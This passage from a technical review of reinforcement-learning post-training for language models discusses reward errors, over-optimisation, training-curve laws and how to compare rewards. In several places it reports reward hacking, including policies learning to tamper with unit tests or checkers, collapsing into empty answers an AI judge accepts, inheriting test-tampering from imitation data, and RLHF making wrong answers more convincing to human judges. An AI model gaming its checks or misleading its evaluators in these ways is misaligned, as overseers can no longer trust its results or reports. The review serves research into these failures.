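The loop can only reinforce what the policy sometimes does, so the range of methods a policy starts with matters too. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught copies of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles written in unfamiliar symbols. Some copies learned only to work forwards from the start of a puzzle, some only to work backwards from its end, and some learned both. All three kinds solved about 80% of the short puzzles. They then trained all three kinds on longer puzzles, using GRPO and the same right-or-wrong reward. The copies with both methods learned which one suited each puzzle and reached at least 95%, while the forward-only copies levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%. Each result held over three runs, and no new method appeared during reinforcement learning.

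A policy can also lose methods during training. Suppose two methods are equally correct and account for 51% and 49% of a policy's correct answers. Under the gradient equations in *Rate or Fate?*, the logit of the more common method rises faster, and without a KL penalty that method eventually displaces the other. An ideal update would multiply the probabilities of both methods by the same factor, which would preserve their proportions. A reward that slightly favours one method early on could therefore decide which method survives, even if it treats both alike from then on. Two policies that keep different methods might score the same on the training problems but differ widely on new problems that need the method one of them lost. The displacement result is derived for exact gradients and a separate logit for each method, and nobody has tested it as an explanation for a performance gap between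 two rewards.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives another reason why outputs become less varied. A language model represents many different contexts with similar internal vectors. In Pythia-2.8B, the average cosine similarity between them was 0.61, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. Rewarding a token in one context therefore also makes it more probable in others. Since the policy samples mostly tokens it already favours, its outputs become more concentrated. Entropy also fell during training in the paper's experiments. However, the argument applies to positive rewards, whereas PPO and GRPO also give negative advantages, which make sampled tokens less probable.

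### Random errors in the checker

According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, random errors shrink the signal by a factor $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. As long as $J$ is positive and there is no KL penalty, the policy should reach the same result as it would without errors, but more slowly. With $J=0.5$, it needs roughly twice as many steps.

Real training runs end before that. In *Checking the Checkers*, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write Python for two passes through the data scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With $J=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

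In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested PPO with random reward errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems without a KL penalty. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the reward of every output. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5%.

| Reward | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 75.85% |
| Correct answer, 40% of questions reversed | 72.02% |
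| Phrases such as "First I need to", answer ignored | 70.21% |

The third row shows that most of the rise from 5% required no information about correctness. Checking the answers added only 5.6 points to the score achieved with the phrase reward. Giving the wrong reward on two fifths of the questions lowered the score by only 4 points, but that was about two thirds of the gain from checking answers. These are peak scores, and accuracy with the phrase reward later declined because the policy reasoned for so long that it ran out of space for an answer.

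Training failed when half of the rewards were reversed, as the theory predicts for $J=0$. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although the theory predicts only slower training at $J=0.4$. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning ability. They also trained Qwen on open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net win rate only 4 points higher than the one trained with a 75%-accurate model, which is within sampling error for 200 test questions. The policy trained with a 65%-accurate model did clearly worse.

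The effect of reward errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. Reversing the rewards of whole groups of outputs left the average late score within 1 point of the clean result at every error rate up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups lowered the best score by 0.9 points, and reversing the rewards of individual programs lowered it by 3.6, though with only two runs.

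The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests why. Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of its advantages, so if this happens to a fraction $p$ of groups, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one. If all eight programs in a group are right, their rewards are still equal after the reversal, so there is no update. Reversing only one of those rewards gives a correct program an advantage of −2.65, which trains the policy to avoid that program.

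Lv and colleagues had claimed the opposite, that errors on individual outputs hardly matter. They used PPO, which does not rescale each group separately, so a lone error has less influence on an easy problem. That might explain the disagreement, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of error under both algorithms.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Random errors partly cancel out, but a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error, which makes that error more frequent. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which training with AI judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model improved with a reward that was right on only 60% of questions. The tasks and models differed, but if accuracy alone determined the outcome, the less accurate reward would have produced the worse result.

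The odds calculation shows how a rare error can become common. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs follow a habit that the checker always rewards, while ordinary reasoning earns a reward 20% of the time. The difference in average reward is 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the habit would spread to half of all outputs in 57 steps if ordinary reasoning's success rate stayed the same. If ordinary reasoning already succeeded 95% of the time, the difference would be 0.05 and the same spread would take about 920 steps. The checker's initial error rate is below 1% in both cases. The calculation fits a finding in *Checking the Checkers* that policies able to tamper with their checker learned to do so most readily when honest rewards were scarce.

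Egashira and colleagues measured such a takeover in their experiments on decimal sums. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled.

They also varied the phrase that triggered the error. As with "python" and "Certainly", common phrases led to collapse if they tended to accompany worse answers and to a plateau if they tended to accompany better ones. Rare phrases that accompanied worse answers mostly disappeared, even though the checker rewarded them. So a phrase that exploits an error doesn't always spread, and the odds calculation doesn't account for the possibility that better behaviors spread first.

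Occasional use of a perfect checker limited the damage. When it was used on one step in ten, performance improved later instead of plateauing. To prevent collapse, Egashira and colleagues had to use it on every second step, and in most cases the policy still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

Chance can determine whether a policy finds an exploit. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which policies learned maths from an AI judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. All ten runs used the same reward and algorithm, so comparing one collapsed run with one successful run would have shown a large gap caused only by chance.

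Training reward can rise while correctness falls. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive conditions under which this happens. They also show that, in general, the observations available during training are not enough to detect errors that the verifier accepts, and they propose auditing some outputs for correctness.

Reward errors that the policy can't exploit tend to stay limited. *Checking the Checkers* reports that incomplete unit tests on one programming dataset inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The amount of wrong code that the tests accepted didn't grow over 800 training steps.

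Wrong answer keys are an intermediate case. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a Qwen maths model on keys containing the model's own typical mistakes. Compared with training on clean keys, accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were. The paper attributes the drop to a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model is rewarded for mistakes it already makes and stops exploring. The model trained on entirely wrong keys did better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when both had several attempts.

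### Repeated rounds

The loop gets longer when developers use a trained policy's outputs to build the next reward. In iterated RLHF, annotators compare outputs from the latest policy, and developers train a new reward model on their choices, then train the policy again with PPO. A flaw in the first reward could carry over into every later round, or the new comparisons could expose it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process. The policy was Pythia-410M, and a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. A small reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, learned from these choices and then supplied the reward for 6,000 steps of PPO. Wolf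 and colleagues ran most set-ups with eight random seeds.

The gap between the learned reward and the gold score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive in that range. The first reward model was trained only on the starting model's outputs, while later ones were also trained on the outputs that PPO had moved the policy towards. Progress slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

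This improvement depended on restarting the policy from the original model in every round. Training on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best. When Wolf and colleagues carried the latest policy forward instead of restarting it, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Two developers with the same first-round difference could therefore see it shrink or persist, depending on which policy they start the next round from.

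The simulation also favours the method, because the gold model both labelled the outputs and judged the results. Its labels were right by definition, so every new comparison corrected the learned reward. Human or AI annotators who make the same mistakes as the reward model would correct it less.

Some methods use no outside labels and treat the policy's most common answer as correct, so errors in the reward can reinforce themselves. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run of this kind in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another study, adding true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random.

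Flaws can also pass from one model to another through imitation. *Checking the Checkers* describes six models that first learned from another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Removing the solutions that failed a genuine check from the imitation data eliminated the inherited cheating.

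## What does a score taken at one moment miss?

A policy's score at one checkpoint depends on how fast it has been learning, how high its score could eventually get, and whether it has already begun to decline. Which of two rewards looks better can therefore depend on when the policies are tested. In the Pythia experiment, the proxy rewards led the ground truth early in training but later lost that lead.

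### Speed and ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated speed from ceiling in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Most runs trained an eight-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured its accuracy on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They found that accuracy after an amount of compute $C$ followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve:

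$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half its possible gain, and the exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $g$ is the share of the possible gain made so far, the formula is equivalent to $g/(1-g)=(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$. With $B=1.5$, doubling the compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.8.

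Suppose two runs both start at 0.20 and have an exponent of 1.5. The fast run has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow run has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 3,000.

| GPU-hours | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The curves cross at about 5,100 GPU-hours. A researcher who stopped both runs at 1,000 hours would report a 9-point advantage for the run that ends 10 points behind.

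Khatri and colleagues observed crossings like this one. The table gives the fitted values for their standard recipe and for two versions of it that started more slowly and ended higher:

| Run | Ceiling | Exponent | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Longer outputs, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |

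Three runs of the standard recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as possible noise. The 0.035-point rise in the ceiling shown in the table is larger than that. But the midpoint also moved by a factor of more than four, so short runs would have favoured the standard recipe.

### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice at a time, starting from an algorithm close to GRPO. The type of loss strongly affected the ceiling, which was much higher with GSPO and CISPO than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits. Adjusting DAPO's upper limit also changed its ceiling, so a clipping range that suits one reward could permanently limit a policy trained on another.

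Numerical precision mattered as much. The program that generates the outputs and the program that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and this discrepancy enters the probability ratio used in the update. Doing the final layer's arithmetic in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding therefore caused a 9-point gap, which between two systems would usually look like evidence about their rewards or algorithms.

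Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how the trainer averages the loss over tokens and outputs, how it normalises advantages, and whether it penalises long answers. Letting the policy keep generating outputs while the trainer updated the weights also saved a lot of time but raised the ceiling only slightly.

Which of the two groups a choice belongs to depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then undid them one by one, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Nearly all of these runs had the same ceiling within the margin of error, including those that went back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision, and they differed mostly in speed. On a larger model, however, 32-bit precision again improved the results. Whether a factor raises the ceiling can therefore depend on the other choices, just as its effect on a single score can.

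Khatri and colleagues used the same reward in all the maths runs, and their algorithms were relatives of PPO without a critic. They did not test whether these curves can be used to compare rewards under PPO, but the extension is plausible. A reward with low variance or random errors should mainly delay the midpoint, while a reward that gives its top score to a mediocre output should lower the ceiling. However, they used the same check to supply the reward and to measure success. With a learned reward, over-optimisation can make the ground-truth score fall, which a sigmoid cannot describe because it only rises.

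Performance declined in some of their runs even though the reward was reliable. At a batch size of 768, training typically broke down once 10–15% of outputs hit the length limit, and performance did not recover by itself. This made their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the earlier part of such a run would forecast a plateau instead of the decline. Rewards that encourage longer reasoning could cause this breakdown sooner, as may have happened to the policy that Lv and colleagues rewarded for reasoning phrases.

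### How far a curve can be extended

Many training runs stop before any plateau is visible. For these, several groups have used a simpler law, called log-linear because accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C)=a+b\log C$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the run. Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, without limit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) shows mathematically why both laws can fit the same run. Over a limited stretch of training, each law closely approximates a simplified model in which the policy learns to choose better reasoning strategies.

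For the fast run in the earlier example, the gap between the two laws' predictions grows with compute. A log-linear curve that matches the run's score and slope at 1,000 GPU-hours predicts 0.43 at 2,000 hours, while the sigmoid predicts 0.42. At 10,000 hours, the log-linear curve predicts 0.61 and the sigmoid predicts 0.49.

Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on two GRPO runs with Qwen3-14B-Base, one on maths problems and the other on maths and coding problems. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps and then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two laws were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the maths run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the run with coding problems began to level off and the sigmoid tracked most of its later scores better. Forecasts were good for maths benchmarks and the average across benchmarks,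 but less reliable for coding and planning.

The fitted ceilings were much less dependable than the forecasts. For the maths run on MATH-500, the fitted ceiling was 100% only because the fitting procedure allowed nothing higher. For the other run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps, even though both fits used the same scores. Scores from a run that hasn't started to level off contain almost no information about its ceiling, and Cheng and colleagues warn against reading these values as long-run limits.

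Khatri and colleagues predicted ceilings more successfully because their runs were longer. In their longest run, a sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (leaving out the first 1,500) gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run did level off near 0.65 by 100,000 hours. A power law, which researchers normally use for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, and 0.74 when the fit left out the first 5,000 hours. In both papers, the successful forecasts reached about two to three times the compute used for fitting. Neither paper supports forecasting out to ten times that compute, which comparing ceilings from short runs would require.

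### When the true score falls

The standard description of over-optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with six billion parameters served as the ground truth. It labelled pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they trained GPT-3 models with PPO against the small reward models, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked the ground-truth score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The ground-truth gain followed

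$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In this formula $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient. The gain first grows at a rate set mostly by $\alpha$, and $\beta$ determines how soon it starts to fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

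Gao and colleagues found that a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size under PPO, while $\beta$ was smaller for larger reward models. Two rewards can then look equal early on and separate later. In this invented example, both have $\alpha=1$, but $\beta$ is 0.3 for the large reward model and 0.4 for the small one:

| KL divergence | Gain with the large reward model | Gain with the small reward model |
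|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 2.01 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 2.46 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 0.79 |

At a divergence of 1, $\log d$ is zero and $\beta$ has no effect, so the two policies tie. The policy trained with the small reward model peaks at a divergence of 20 and has lost more than half of its gain by 100. The formula is unreliable very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite, but a tie can also occur at a larger divergence. If the small reward model had $\alpha=1.14$, its policy would lead until the divergence reached about 16 and trail after that.

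Random errors in the reward cannot produce this decline by themselves. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both with bell-shaped distributions. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then favors both true quality and lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, two thirds of any rise in the proxy is real, so the true score keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length.

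In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but its ground-truth score at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings. If it holds, policies trained on two different rewards with the same KL coefficient may have stopped at different points on their curves, and their final scores would then reflect both the quality of the reward and the stopping point.

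### Later tests of the formula

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the ground truth. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

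Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A rule for the height of the peak came from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

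The reasoning treats the task as picking the best of many candidates whose true rewards follow a bell curve. A policy that diverges only a little cannot concentrate on the best candidates, even if they are known. Extra divergence is useless or harmful when there are too few comparisons to identify those candidates.

To test how peak gain depends on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ form explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gain. A plain $\log M$ did almost as well in several cases, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 11%.

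The rule implies that a reward model trained on more data can support a larger move away from the starting policy. At the same KL divergence, a reward model trained on few comparisons may be past its peak while one trained on many has yet to reach its own. But these results come from best-of-N selection and reweighting stored outputs, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies to future work, so PPO could reach its peak at a very different divergence.

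### The best checkpoint

Many papers report the best checkpoint from each run. This is fairer than stopping every run at the same arbitrary step, since slow runs get time to catch up, but it leaves any later decline out of the results. For example, two policies might both peak at 64% after 500 steps, then fall to 63% and 40% by step 2,000. Their best checkpoints tie, but the reward used to train the second policy is safe only if someone measures the true score during training and stops in time. Developers may not be able to measure it often enough when it requires human judgement.

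Picking the maximum also favours noisy or frequently tested runs. If a policy's real accuracy is constant and each of 10 tests has an independent error of about 1 point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With 20 tests, the excess is about 1.9 points. Repeated tests on the same questions share some errors, which makes the bias smaller, but it can still matter when scores under different rewards differ by a point or less. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes the bias.

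With several benchmarks there may be no best checkpoint at all. In an appendix, Ivison and colleagues continued their strongest PPO run, with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, from one pass through the prompts to three:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Course of the score |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended answers, compared by an AI judge | Still rising after three passes |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | Best after one pass, then falling |
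| IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions about the answer | Best after about half a pass, then falling |
| MMLU | Factual knowledge | Nearly flat |

Someone deciding when to stop training would have continued for at least three passes based on AlpacaEval 2 alone, but stopped after about 500 steps based on IFEval alone. This was a single run, so the exact positions of the peaks may be partly chance. The two benchmarks probably differed because the reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2 therefore measured something close to the proxy reward, and its scores could keep rising after the policy had started to lose other abilities.

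The KL coefficient had a similar effect. Weakening the penalty raised AlpacaEval 2 scores and lowered GSM8K scores. The overall average fell sharply with the 13B reward model but was more stable with the 70B one, which did best with a weaker penalty. Ivison and colleagues therefore used a coefficient of 0.0325 for the large reward models and 0.05 for the small ones. Using 0.05 for both would have understated the best result achievable with the large reward model.

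### Measures of a whole run

Researchers can summarise a run by other numbers than its score at one checkpoint, but these numbers can also disagree. Here is how the fast and slow runs from the earlier example compare on several of them:

| Measure | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 1,000 GPU-hours | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Score at 10,000 GPU-hours | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPU-hours needed to reach 0.40 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
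| GPU-hours needed to reach 0.55 | never | 11,000 |
| Average score over the first 10,000 GPU-hours | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Average score over the first 20,000 GPU-hours | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The time a run takes to reach a threshold score is easy to understand and useful for planning training. But it depends on which threshold is chosen, and it is undefined for runs that never reach the threshold. It also leaves out what happens afterwards, so a policy that reaches 0.40 and then collapses gets the same result as one that reaches 0.40 at the same time and keeps improving.

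The average score over a run, which is the area under its curve divided by its length, uses every checkpoint, so it is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Early progress raises the average for the whole run, and at 10,000 GPU-hours it still slightly favours the fast run, even though that run is now 5 points behind. Extending both runs makes the average favour the slow run. Putting compute on a logarithmic axis switches it back to the fast run, because early training then gets more weight. A policy with a steady score can also have the same average as one whose score rises high and then falls.

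A fitted ceiling is the natural measure for the claim that one reward contains more useful information than another, because it doesn't depend on how fast a system learns. But estimating it takes long runs and assumes that the score never falls as training continues. The ceiling is also of little use to a developer who has only 1,000 GPU-hours.

For that developer, the most relevant measure is scores at equal compute, compared at the available budget. Equal compute could mean equal GPU-hours or an equal number of updates. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, each step took more GPU-hours as the policy's answers grew longer. If one reward encourages longer answers than another, its policy gets fewer updates in the same GPU-hours and uses more GPU-hours for the same number of updates. Either definition can therefore put one of the rewards at a disadvantage.

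Comparing policies at equal KL divergence is meant to show how much true improvement each reward produces for a given amount of change. This is useful for studying over-optimisation, because a reward no longer looks safer than it is just because its policy has moved less. But divergence also counts changes unrelated to quality, such as a new habit of phrasing. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-N for similar gains, and they advise against using divergence to compare algorithms. The same objection could apply to two rewards under PPO if one of them causes more incidental changes. One policy may also need many more training steps than another to reach the same divergence.

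Plotting the whole training curve loses the least information. If the plot shows the proxy and the ground truth together, a reader can tell a run that has levelled off from one that is exploiting its reward. An average over repeated runs can mislead. If half of the runs collapse at different times, the average declines gradually, although no individual policy does. Plotting each run separately avoids this. The choice of benchmark also matters. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, accuracy kept improving on held-out problems from the training collection after it had stopped improving on outside benchmarks.

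## What yardstick and how many runs does an attribution need?

To compare two training rewards, researchers need a score that means the same thing for both policies, and enough training runs to tell a real difference from luck. The rewards can't provide that score. Suppose one policy ends training with an average of 2.1 from a learned reward model and another with 0.8 from an answer checker. The 0.8 means 80% of outputs passed the check, but the 2.1 means little by itself because a learned reward has no natural zero point or scale.

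Scoring both policies with both rewards is more informative than putting the rewards on one scale. A common scale wouldn't solve the problem, because training has pushed each policy towards whatever its own reward scores too highly. Each policy would normally outscore the other under its own reward, so one that also does so under the other's reward is probably better. If each scores higher only under its own reward, the comparison is undecided.

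### Choosing a shared yardstick

Any shared yardstick $U$ is an imperfect measure of the ground truth $G$. If $b=U-G$ is its error on an output and bars denote averages over a policy's outputs, the measured gap is

$$\bar U(\pi_1)-\bar U(\pi_2)=\big[\bar G(\pi_1)-\bar G(\pi_2)\big]+\big[\bar b(\pi_1)-\bar b(\pi_2)\big]$$

Errors that raise both policies' scores equally don't change the gap between them. A judge that overrates long answers doesn't affect the gap if both policies write at the same length, but it gives an advantage to a policy whose reward led it to write more. A yardstick can therefore be accurate on average and still bias the comparison between the two rewards.

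Human judgement is the obvious yardstick for open-ended requests, but people tend to favour a policy trained on their own preferences, and they may not have time to find errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether answers were correct, and reported that training had made wrong answers more convincing.

A held-out test with known answers doesn't depend on taste, but it measures only what its questions cover. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), maths and coding scores were similar across runs from the fifth epoch on, while runs with a learned reward model did much better on open-ended requests than runs with a program-checked reward. A maths test alone would have missed most of this difference. The runs also differed in their training prompts, so the reward may not explain all of it. Held-out questions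 can also resemble the training questions too closely. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on a benchmark's training set scored nearly as well as models trained directly on its test set. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of good performance on other kinds of problem.

A strong reward model can also serve as the ground truth, as in the studies of over-optimisation. But it is a poor yardstick for comparing two independent rewards if one of them was trained on its labels or shares its base model.

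### One small experiment, conflicting verdicts

When a program checks answers to assign rewards, the code that extracts the final answer often determines both the reward and the test score. In 2026 a researcher with limited computing power studied this overlap by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 grade-school maths problems, using three extraction rules. A lenient rule accepted the correct number anywhere in the output, a second took the last number, and a strict rule took only a number inside answer tags.

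To see which rule was most faithful, the researcher had an AI judge identify the model's real final answer in 500 outputs. The last-number rule agreed with the judge best, with an F1 score (which combines false acceptances and false rejections) of 0.94. The lenient rule scored 0.81 and the strict one 0.47. The researcher then trained a separate copy of the model with each rule as the reward and tested the copies on 50 problems in two ways:

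| Reward used in training | AI judge, most probable token at each step | Last-number rule, randomly sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46% | 26.5% |
| Lenient rule | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last-number rule | 32% | 32.5% |
| Strict rule | 48% | 28.2% |

Training with the last-number rule looks like a 6-point gain in the right-hand column and a 14-point loss in the left-hand one. The strict rule produced the best model in one column and the weakest of the three trained models in the other. The columns differ in both the scoring and how the model chose its tokens, so the table can't show which caused these reversals. The choice of tokens explains most of the difference in how high the scores are overall, since the starting model scored about 44% under the last-number rule when it always chose the most probable token.

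The strict rule also made the model trained with it look better than it was. Under that rule, the model's accuracy rose from 10% to 27%, but the share of its outputs with answer tags also rose, from 42% to 89%. If tagged answers had been correct as often as before, the extra tags alone would have raised accuracy to about 21%.

Each reward had only one training run, and each question on the 50-question test is worth 2 points. The 14-point drop is about 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are independent, so the rankings could easily change in a repeat. The result was much clearer in a separate run that rewarded only the format, where the format reward reached 100% while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%.

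Extraction can distort larger experiments too. *Where and What to Reward?* trained one model on maths with a program-checked reward and another on maths with a learned reward model. After one epoch, the first scored 7.3 on the coding test HumanEval and the second scored 73.2. Most of that gap reflected how quickly each run had learned the response format.

### When the reward model cannot see the evidence

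A dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiments shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a result even when the yardstick is sound. In one of their tasks, the policy answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. After PPO, the reward was higher but the answers were no more accurate. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of a standard RLHF pipeline.

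Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. It could reward a convincing argument but had no means of checking it. The policy saw only the beginning of the story, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86–88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues then changed the set-up and trained again with PPO:

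| Model and prompt | Story | Result of PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer before argument | Cut for the policy, missing for the reward model | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning before answer | Cut for the policy, missing for the reward model | Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but did not fall as reward rose |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning before answer | Complete for both | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

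The last two rows show that the missing text prevented PPO from improving accuracy. The policy and the reward model got the full story at the same time, so this effect can't be attributed to the reward alone. Chandna and colleagues also attribute the original exploitation of the reward entirely to the missing information, but the exploitation had already disappeared with the new model and prompt in their second row, which counts against this explanation. Testing the fourth combination, Llama 2 with the full story, would help separate the causes, but Llama 2 can't take in enough text. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, and they retrained only one of the original set-ups.

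Wen's team replied that they limited the reward model's information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long source in the time they have. They also said that popular training programs commonly cut long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still describe the behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line. Their argument concerns whether the set-up is realistic, and the comparison still shows that the same algorithm either failed or succeeded at improving accuracy depending on what the policy and the reward model could see.

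### How many runs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of scores between runs that differ only in their random seed, and $n$ the number of runs for each combination of reward and algorithm. A simple difference involves two averages, and an interaction, which is a difference between two differences, involves four. Their standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}}$$

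With $\sigma=1$ point and three runs per combination, the standard errors are 0.82 points for a difference and 1.15 for an interaction. The usual interval of two standard errors either side is too narrow here, because three runs also give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a 95% interval for the average of three runs extends 4.3 standard errors either side, compared with 1.96 for a very large sample. Pooling the estimates of $\sigma$ across combinations reduces this multiplier, but the intervals in this example are still about ±2.3 points for a difference and ±2.7 for an interaction.

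To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly

$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

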